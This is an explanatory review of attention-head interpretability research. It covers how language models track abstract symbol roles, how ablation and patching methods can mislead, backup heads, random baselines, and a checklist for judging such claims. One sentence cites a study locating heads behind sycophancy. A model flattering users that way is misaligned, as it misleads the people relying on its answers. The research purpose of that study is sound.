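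The flip rate also depends on when in training the researchers measure it. Li and Webb generally measured it when accuracy first reached 95%. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after that point. In the 50-token case, a model the size of GPT-2 Small had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off, and the flip rate caught up only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller model, with half a million parameters, took longer to learn the task but had a flip rate of 96% when it did.

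A model may track roles even if its flip rate is low. With few tokens, the model might represent "iac as an A" and "ptest as an A" in unrelated ways, and averaging over tokens would miss both. The flip rate is stronger evidence when combined with the swapped-role test.

### What the training results say about attention heads

The models in these experiments mostly had the same design as GPT-2 Small, and three heads in the first layer passed the patching, attention and similarity tests for symbol abstraction heads. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the original GPT-2 Small's poor results. Its training data seems a better explanation, although the original also had to learn everything else in its training text.

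The trained models applied the role-based rule without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads, two of the three kinds of head found in Llama. The residual stream at the last position held the two query tokens in separate A and B directions, and the middle layers rotated these directions so that the correct token ended up where the model reads its answer. Li and Webb trained a probe on ABA prompts to detect whether the first query token was the answer, then tested it on ABB prompts. The probe's output always followed the token's role in layers 0 to 4 and the correct answer from layer 7 onward.

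Even a plain MLP, which has no attention, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs when given all the token embeddings joined into one long vector. Its flip rate also fell as the bias in the training data rose. A high flip rate is therefore evidence about the model as a whole, and only patching individual heads can show that a particular head carries the role.

The MLP result doesn't contradict the proof by Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, that standard MLPs can't extend such rules to symbols absent from training, however much data they get. Li and Webb's test prompts recombine tokens from the training vocabulary, so the MLP only had to handle 10,000 tokens it had already seen, which is less demanding than handling a new one.

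For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the error on unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training samples, δ sets the allowed chance of failure, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures diversity. If the most common token appears in a fraction p of the samples for some pattern, ρ is 1/p. A prompt with four different tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of V gives ρ = V/4, which is 25 when V is 100 and 2,500 when V is 10,000. The diversity term is ten times smaller for the larger vocabulary.

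This agrees with the direction of Li and Webb's results but can't predict their flip rates. The theorem covers a one-layer transformer that labels a pattern with a number, and only the final layer is trained. Writing the missing token is harder than labeling the pattern, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that transformers with large embeddings fail to copy a token they never saw in training.

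Other research on small models supports the role of training data. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on multiplication facts such as "kc = f", in which each letter stands for a different element in every sequence. When letters have fixed meanings, models tend to store numerical structure in the embeddings. These models could not do that, and learned to use relations between facts instead. One head did most of the copying. To complete "kc =", it attended to the answer of an earlier "kc = f" or, if there was none, to the answer of "ck = f". The vocabulary had only 16 letters, so a large one is not essential if a token's identity gives no information about its meaning.

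Diversity also affects other shortcuts. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) reports that varying the distance between a trigger token and its earlier occurrence steers a transformer toward an induction head rather than a position-based rule. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used between 8 and 1,024 different processes to generate training sequences. The models fell into regimes that either memorized those processes or generalized beyond them, and attention patterns differed between regimes.

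### From short patterns to ordinary text

Tokens in ordinary text vary in how fixed their roles are. "Alice" is almost always a name and "tall" almost never is, but a variable called "x" can have nearly any role in a program. Li and Webb's second task is somewhat closer to prose. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model has to answer "tall" (the actual prompts used arbitrary tokens). The flip rate was 100% when any token could be a name or an attribute, and 44% when each token was always one or the other. Keeping each token in one class weakened the use of roles but did not eliminate it, at least with a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens.

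The three-stage pattern in Llama 3.1 70B also extends to tasks with meaningful items. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms* tested letter strings, such as turning "i j k" into "i j l", and verbal analogies that end in the same word but use different relations. For example, "idle" completes "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic :" as an antonym and "impoverished : poor, courageous : brave, lazy :" as a synonym. In both tasks, the heads that carried the relation came before those that fetched the item.

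But they were often different heads. These are the correlations between each head's scores on two tasks:

| Head | ABA/ABB and letter strings | ABA/ABB and verbal analogies | Antonyms and synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.46 |

A symbolic induction head that helps with antonyms tends to help less with synonyms, or to hurt performance on them. Across tasks, the order of the stages is much more consistent than which heads carry them out. A role head found with ABA prompts may not do the same job in a sentence.

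In the letter-string prompts, the MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. The model seems to retrieve the old letter first and then change it to the next or previous one. Models may continue number sequences in a similar way, with MLP 9 possibly doing most of the incrementing in GPT-2 Small.

Longer patterns are harder for models, even when the symbols have no meaning. On the eight patterns used by Pinier and colleagues, such as AAABAAA, Llama 3.1 70B was right 70.5% of the time. In the same study, an average of 46.7% of all heads across 17 models shifted their attention in a way that resembled a "novelty" profile, which favours the symbol that occurs only once. Attention to the B in AAABAAA is therefore common, and is weak evidence that a head represents the pattern.

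Finding an item by its position may work less well in long texts. A line with three items has obvious first, second and third positions, and symbolic induction heads appear to rely on this. In the long lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, position mattered much less for items in the middle. Role heads might therefore matter less in a long document than in an ABA prompt, though no one seems to have measured this.

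Artificial prompts can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) placed a pair of random tokens in 256-token sequences and repeated the first of the pair at the end. Three models with about a billion active parameters predicted the second token at most 5% of the time. Xu therefore also tested induction heads on web text, at positions where the next token had appeared before. For role heads, code may be the best natural text for this kind of test. In "a = 1; b = 2; print(a)", swapping the two variable names throughout changes each name's role but leaves the answer the same.

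To connect roles with token format, an experimenter could write the repeated item in two notations:

> 7 ^ lamp ^ seven
>
> 4 ^ chair ^ four
>
> 9 ^ apple ^

In "7 ^ lamp ^ seven", a symbol abstraction head that matches values would attend to the 7, while one that matches tokens would have no earlier "seven" to attend to. The ABB version, "lamp ^ 7 ^ seven", tests whether the head still attends to the 7 when the 7 changes position, and "7 ^ lamp ^ 7" measures the head's response to an exact repeat. In Llama 3.1 70B, the queries of these heads reflect the token more than the role, so the response to "seven" may well be weaker than the response to a repeated 7.

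## Removing heads to test whether the response matters

Suppose a head attends from "seven" to an earlier 7 and writes "eight". The model might give the same answer without that head, because other heads or MLPs may produce the same effect. Ablating the head tests whether the model needs it, but how much performance drops depends heavily on what replaces the head's output and which other parts of the model are still working.

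### What replaces the head's output

Zero ablation is the simplest choice because it needs no reference prompts. But later layers may rely on the head's average output and may never have received a zero from it in training. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small, so they replaced a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts (mean ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also lists resample ablation, which uses the head's output on another prompt picked at random.

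*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a part that changes with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the changing part. A head that writes the same vector for any text would therefore seem important under zero ablation but useless under mean ablation. Responses to format and content change with the prompt, so mean ablation is usually the better test for them.

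The choice of replacement sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the outputs of the five most important heads for school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages. Removing five random heads reduced it by 6%. But *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit fell when resampled outputs were used instead of averages, and rose with the number of prompts in the average.

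Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation for such differences. Take an internal value that is a on one prompt and a′ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and let m be the midpoint between them. Replacing the value with v gives a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps one prompt's value for the other's. If a is 5 and a′ is 3, setting the value to zero (zero ablation) gives a dose of −4, far beyond a swap. If a is 3 and a′ is 5, the dose is +4, so zero ablation strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

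The code also has to remove a head's output before the layer mixes it with the others. A GPT-2 layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads, then mixes them by multiplying them by one matrix. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removes part of every head's output. On a copying task, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

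### Choosing the reference prompts

Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever they share. For a head tested on "2 3 4", some possible references are:

| Reference prompts | What the average keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Other ordered runs, such as "5 6 7" | The items are digits and rise by one | Which numbers they are |
| Random or shuffled numbers, such as "8 1 4" | The items are digits | Which numbers they are, and their order |
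| The same run in mixed notation, such as "2 three 4" and "two 3 four" | The values and their order | The notation |

Lan and colleagues used random numbers as the reference. They also tried ordered runs from 11 to 20 as the reference for runs from 1 to 10, but realized that this left the sequential information in place. They also tried averaging over the test prompts. When they ablated every head except 9.1, GPT-2 Small kept 33% of its preference for the right digit with the first reference and 47% with the second, which they considered inflated.

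Neither team replaced a head's output with its average over prompts in mixed notation, which would test the role of format most directly. If this replacement makes the model give "5" and "five" similar probabilities, both still higher than those of other numbers, the head helps to set the answer's notation but not its value.

For activation patching, L and colleagues repeated an item, changing "1 2 3 4" to "1 2 3 3". These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so every head's output at the first three numbers is identical in both prompts, and only the last position can differ. Patching therefore restores almost nothing for a head whose important output is at the earlier numbers. Restoring head 4.4 gave a score of −0.06 and restoring 7.11 gave −0.08, so each moved the model slightly away from the right answer. When the reference prompt uses random numbers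 instead, both heads rank among the most important.

Lan and colleagues report that the most important components stayed the same when they tried repeats and permutations. So the disagreement may also come from the method, because restoring one head to a damaged run is a different test from removing it from a working run.

### Results for GPT-2 Small

Lan and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of the correct next item and the last item in the prompt. They removed each head in two settings, the full model and a pruned circuit. To build the circuit, they replaced components with their averages one at a time, and left a component out if the model kept at least 80% of its original logit difference. They repeated this until they could remove nothing more. The table gives the loss in performance from removing one head:

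| Head | Numerals: circuit | Numerals: full model | Number words: circuit | Number words: full model | Months: circuit | Months: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 5% | 79% | 92% | 52% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 14% | 19% | 38% | not in circuit | 13% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 13% | 34% | 52% | 73% | 54% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 47% | 45% | 62% | 45% | 47% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 9% | 28% | 30% | 43% | 44% |

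Head 4.4 matters for all three kinds of sequence, so it isn't only a digit head. Lan and colleagues write that it matters more for digits than for number words, but the circuit figures they cite are nearly equal, at 33% and 34%. In the full model, the loss is four times as large for number words as for digits.

That doesn't mean head 4.4 specializes in number words either. In the full model, removing any of the five heads hurts performance more on number words than on numerals, and so does removing any of the twelve MLPs. GPT-2 Small's performance seems to be more sensitive to damage of any kind when it continues number words. A comparison between notations therefore needs to account for how sensitive performance on each task is to damage in general.

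Head 1.5 links numerals to each other even when they are out of order, but its output must depend on which numbers appear or on their order, as well as on their type. Removing the head means replacing its output with an average over random numerals. That average preserves the type, so removing the head would have almost no effect if type were all it contributed.

The results for head 0.1 are harder to explain. Lan and colleagues think this duplicate-token head responds to the repeated words in their templates, such as "born in". But the numeral and number-word prompts use the same templates, so those words alone can't explain why the loss is 5% for one and 92% for the other.

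### Backup heads

Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Small has backup paths for numerals. If another head can take over from head 0.1, removing 0.1 from the full model reduces performance only slightly. Removing it from the pruned circuit, which lacks the other head, reduces performance more. Heads 1.5, 4.4 and 9.1 show the same pattern for numerals.

Backup heads can't explain the results for number words, because removing any of the five heads hurts performance more in the full model than in the pruned circuit. Removing a head may also disturb later heads, which then produce misleading outputs. In the pruned circuit, many of those later heads' outputs are fixed at their averages, so the removal can't affect them.

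The best-known example of backup heads comes from Wang and colleagues. In their task with Mary and John, three "name mover" heads copy the right answer, "Mary", to the end of the prompt. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers called eight of these other heads "backup name movers" and guessed that the backups arose because the model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

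*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation across model sizes and families, though it is usually incomplete. Some of the compensation comes from heads that normally lower the probability of the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the Mary-and-John task to heads 10.7 and 11.10. These heads lower the probability of names they attend to, and they attend to the names less once the name movers are removed.

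Ahmad and colleagues think compensation generally happens because some heads oppose the signal all along, and their opposition shrinks when the signal does. In their account, no head switches on after the damage. A head that switched on would show no change until enough of the signal had gone, and then rise. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the Mary-and-John circuit instead changed roughly linearly as the signal shrank, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three did not fit this pattern, so some heads may still be backups in the usual sense.

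Under either account, a small loss is weak evidence that a head is unimportant. With pruning, a head's place in the circuit can also depend on the order of testing. If two heads can each do a job alone, researchers remove the first one they test because it looks dispensable, and the other then looks essential.

Removing heads together helps identify such cases. If two heads back each other up, removing both has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. If they are steps in the same process, removing either one breaks it, so removing both has a smaller effect than the sum. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, reports that removing six heads together had only 17 to 24% of the sum of their separate effects. It concludes that the heads compensate for each other, but it seems simpler to explain the result as steps in a shared process.

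### Random heads as a baseline

Most heads matter little on their own. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 test of BERT, an older language model, in which most of the 144 heads contributed little. But removing several heads at once can do general damage, so researchers compare the resulting loss with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. The random heads should also come from the same layers, because damage to an early layer affects every later one.

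Huang's study of GPT-2 Small is a good example of this comparison. The task was to repeat the last word of a four-word list. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

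Accuracy would have been a poor measure because it can miss changes that show up in log-probability. The intact model was right 99.5% of the time and could lose a lot of confidence without changing its answer. On an arithmetic task it scored 0%, so accuracy could not fall.

Huang also used the arithmetic task to check whether the five heads (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) were specific to copying. Removing them affected copying more than arithmetic, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078) and was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.27). None of the five is a known induction head in this model, although copying is a standard induction task. The heads with the largest ablation effects may therefore be generally useful early heads rather than the ones that perform the step under study.

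Comparing the chosen heads with a single random set of heads is not enough. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested heads in a model that processes images and text. When they forced 100 random heads to attend to a chosen part of an image, the score for how far this steered the answer ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, depending on which heads were drawn. With only one random set, almost any chosen heads could have looked good or bad by comparison.

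### Results for Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues found three important heads in Llama-2-7B. Removing head 20.17 from the pruned circuits lowered performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. Removing head 5.25 or head 16.0 lowered it by 13% to 29%. Performance might drop less in the full model if other heads can take over.

The researchers then used zero ablation on the full model. For sequences and arithmetic, they removed all the heads in one of the three circuits, about 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024, and compared the result with 50 random sets of 100 heads. For word problems they removed only the three important heads. The table shows the share of prompts that the model then got wrong:

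| Prompt | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences rising by 1 | 96–100% | 3% |
| Sequences rising by 3 | 100% | 28% |
| Double-digit addition | 98–100% | 33% |
| Single-digit addition | 46–92% | 16% |
| Which month is it after Y months? | 37% | 13% |
| Which date is it in Y days? | 24% | 9% |

The results for whole circuits show little about any single head. The three circuits share only 16 heads, and the results would look the same if those 16 were the only ones that mattered and the other 70 or so in each circuit were irrelevant. Removing the months circuit also broke 98% of the sequences rising by 1, so a head in that circuit isn't necessarily specific to months. All the prompts involve numbers or dates, so the tests don't show whether the model could still do unrelated tasks.

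Large sets of heads are also hard to compare with random ones. Lan and colleagues kept the 16 shared heads out of their random sets but didn't match the sets by layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a group of 443 heads in Pythia-2.8B included more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so any set with the same number of heads in each layer had to overlap with it. The closest match shared 222 heads with the group, and removing it did almost as much damage.

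The word problems are more informative because they involve only three heads, but the effects are weaker. Removing the three heads made the model fail 16 of 43 month problems and 10 of 41 date problems, all of which it had solved when intact. Removing random heads made it fail about 5 and 4. If the researchers left one of the three heads in place, the model still solved the month problems. In the date problems, the wrong answers were often only a few days off.

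Simple sequences such as "1 2 3" were harder to disrupt. For most of them, the researchers had to remove about 40 to 80 heads, perhaps because the model has many backups for counting. Results for Spanish were mixed. Removing either head 16.0 or head 20.17 stopped the model from continuing "uno dos tres", but it failed on "seis siete ocho" only when the researchers removed a whole set of heads. With so few Spanish prompts, this is at most a hint that these heads handle number words in more than one language.

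### Attention without much effect: the 17-model comparison

Pinier and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a head can have a recognizable attention pattern yet contribute little to the answer. In patterns such as AAABAAA, "novelty heads" attend to the B, which occurs only once, and "repetition heads" attend to repeated symbols, such as the second A. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that novelty heads attend to is also the correct answer.

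The researchers ranked the heads in each of 17 models in several ways. They removed more and more heads from the top of each ranking, using zero ablation, and compared the accuracy with that after removing equally many random heads. Testing many sizes avoids an arbitrary choice of how many heads to remove. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses a similar design to compare content-sensitive heads with abstraction-sensitive ones. The largest average losses beyond random removal were:

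| Heads removed | Largest loss beyond random | Share of all heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 43 points | 12.5% |
| Concept-vector heads | 21 points | 19.5% |
| Repetition heads | 11 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty heads | at most 0.3 points | any |

Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads for most numbers of heads removed. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 novelty heads, about a sixth of the model's heads, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%. Removing 125 function-vector heads lowered it to below the 25% expected from guessing. Novelty heads were also less important than random ones in seven of eight further tasks, including retrieval and few-shot learning.

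Removing the function-vector heads has the largest effect partly because the researchers selected them for their estimated effect on the right answer in the same kind of task. They used open-ended prompts to select the heads and multiple-choice prompts to test removing them, which reduces the circularity but doesn't eliminate it. Still, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also concludes that function-vector heads drive learning from examples more than induction heads do. The comparison between novelty and repetition heads is fairer because the researchers selected both by attention alone.

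That contrast also depends on which layers the heads are in, and the random sets did not match the layers of the chosen heads. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 70B, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 repetition heads and then 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers. Removing the repetition heads lowered performance by 5.5 points, while removing the novelty heads lowered it by 15. So some novelty heads do matter, and their mild effect in the main test may come partly from which layers the top-ranked ones are in.

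After the 130 repetition heads were removed, a classifier still identified the pattern in later layers every time. The model still represented the pattern but had lost something else it needed for the answer.

Function-vector heads attend to the same distinctive symbol as novelty heads, so where a head attends can't show whether the model uses that head. Conversely, *Gotta Catch them all* reports that none of six measures, most of them based on attention, singled out a layer's most influential heads. Attention can still help find candidate heads. When Kadir and Sonntag chose heads by how strongly the words of a question attended to the relevant part of an image, the model needed those heads more than random ones. This was not true when they used attention from the last token of the prompt.

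### A checklist for judging a published claim

- **Prompts:** Do they vary notation separately from category, order and position? A "number head" should have faced 3 and "three" in the same slot.
- **Attention and output:** Did the researchers test what the head writes, or only where it attends?
- **Replacement:** If they used an average, what do the reference prompts have in common? The test can't detect the loss of anything they share.
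- **Setting:** Did they remove the head from the full model, a pruned circuit or both?
- **Number of heads:** Does a claim about one head rest on removing dozens?
- **Baseline:** Did they compare the loss with many random sets of the same size from the same layers?
- **Measure:** Could the score still fall, and would it register a loss of confidence that leaves the answer unchanged?
- **Selection:** Did they choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another?
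- **Specificity:** Did removing the head do less harm to an unrelated task of similar fragility?
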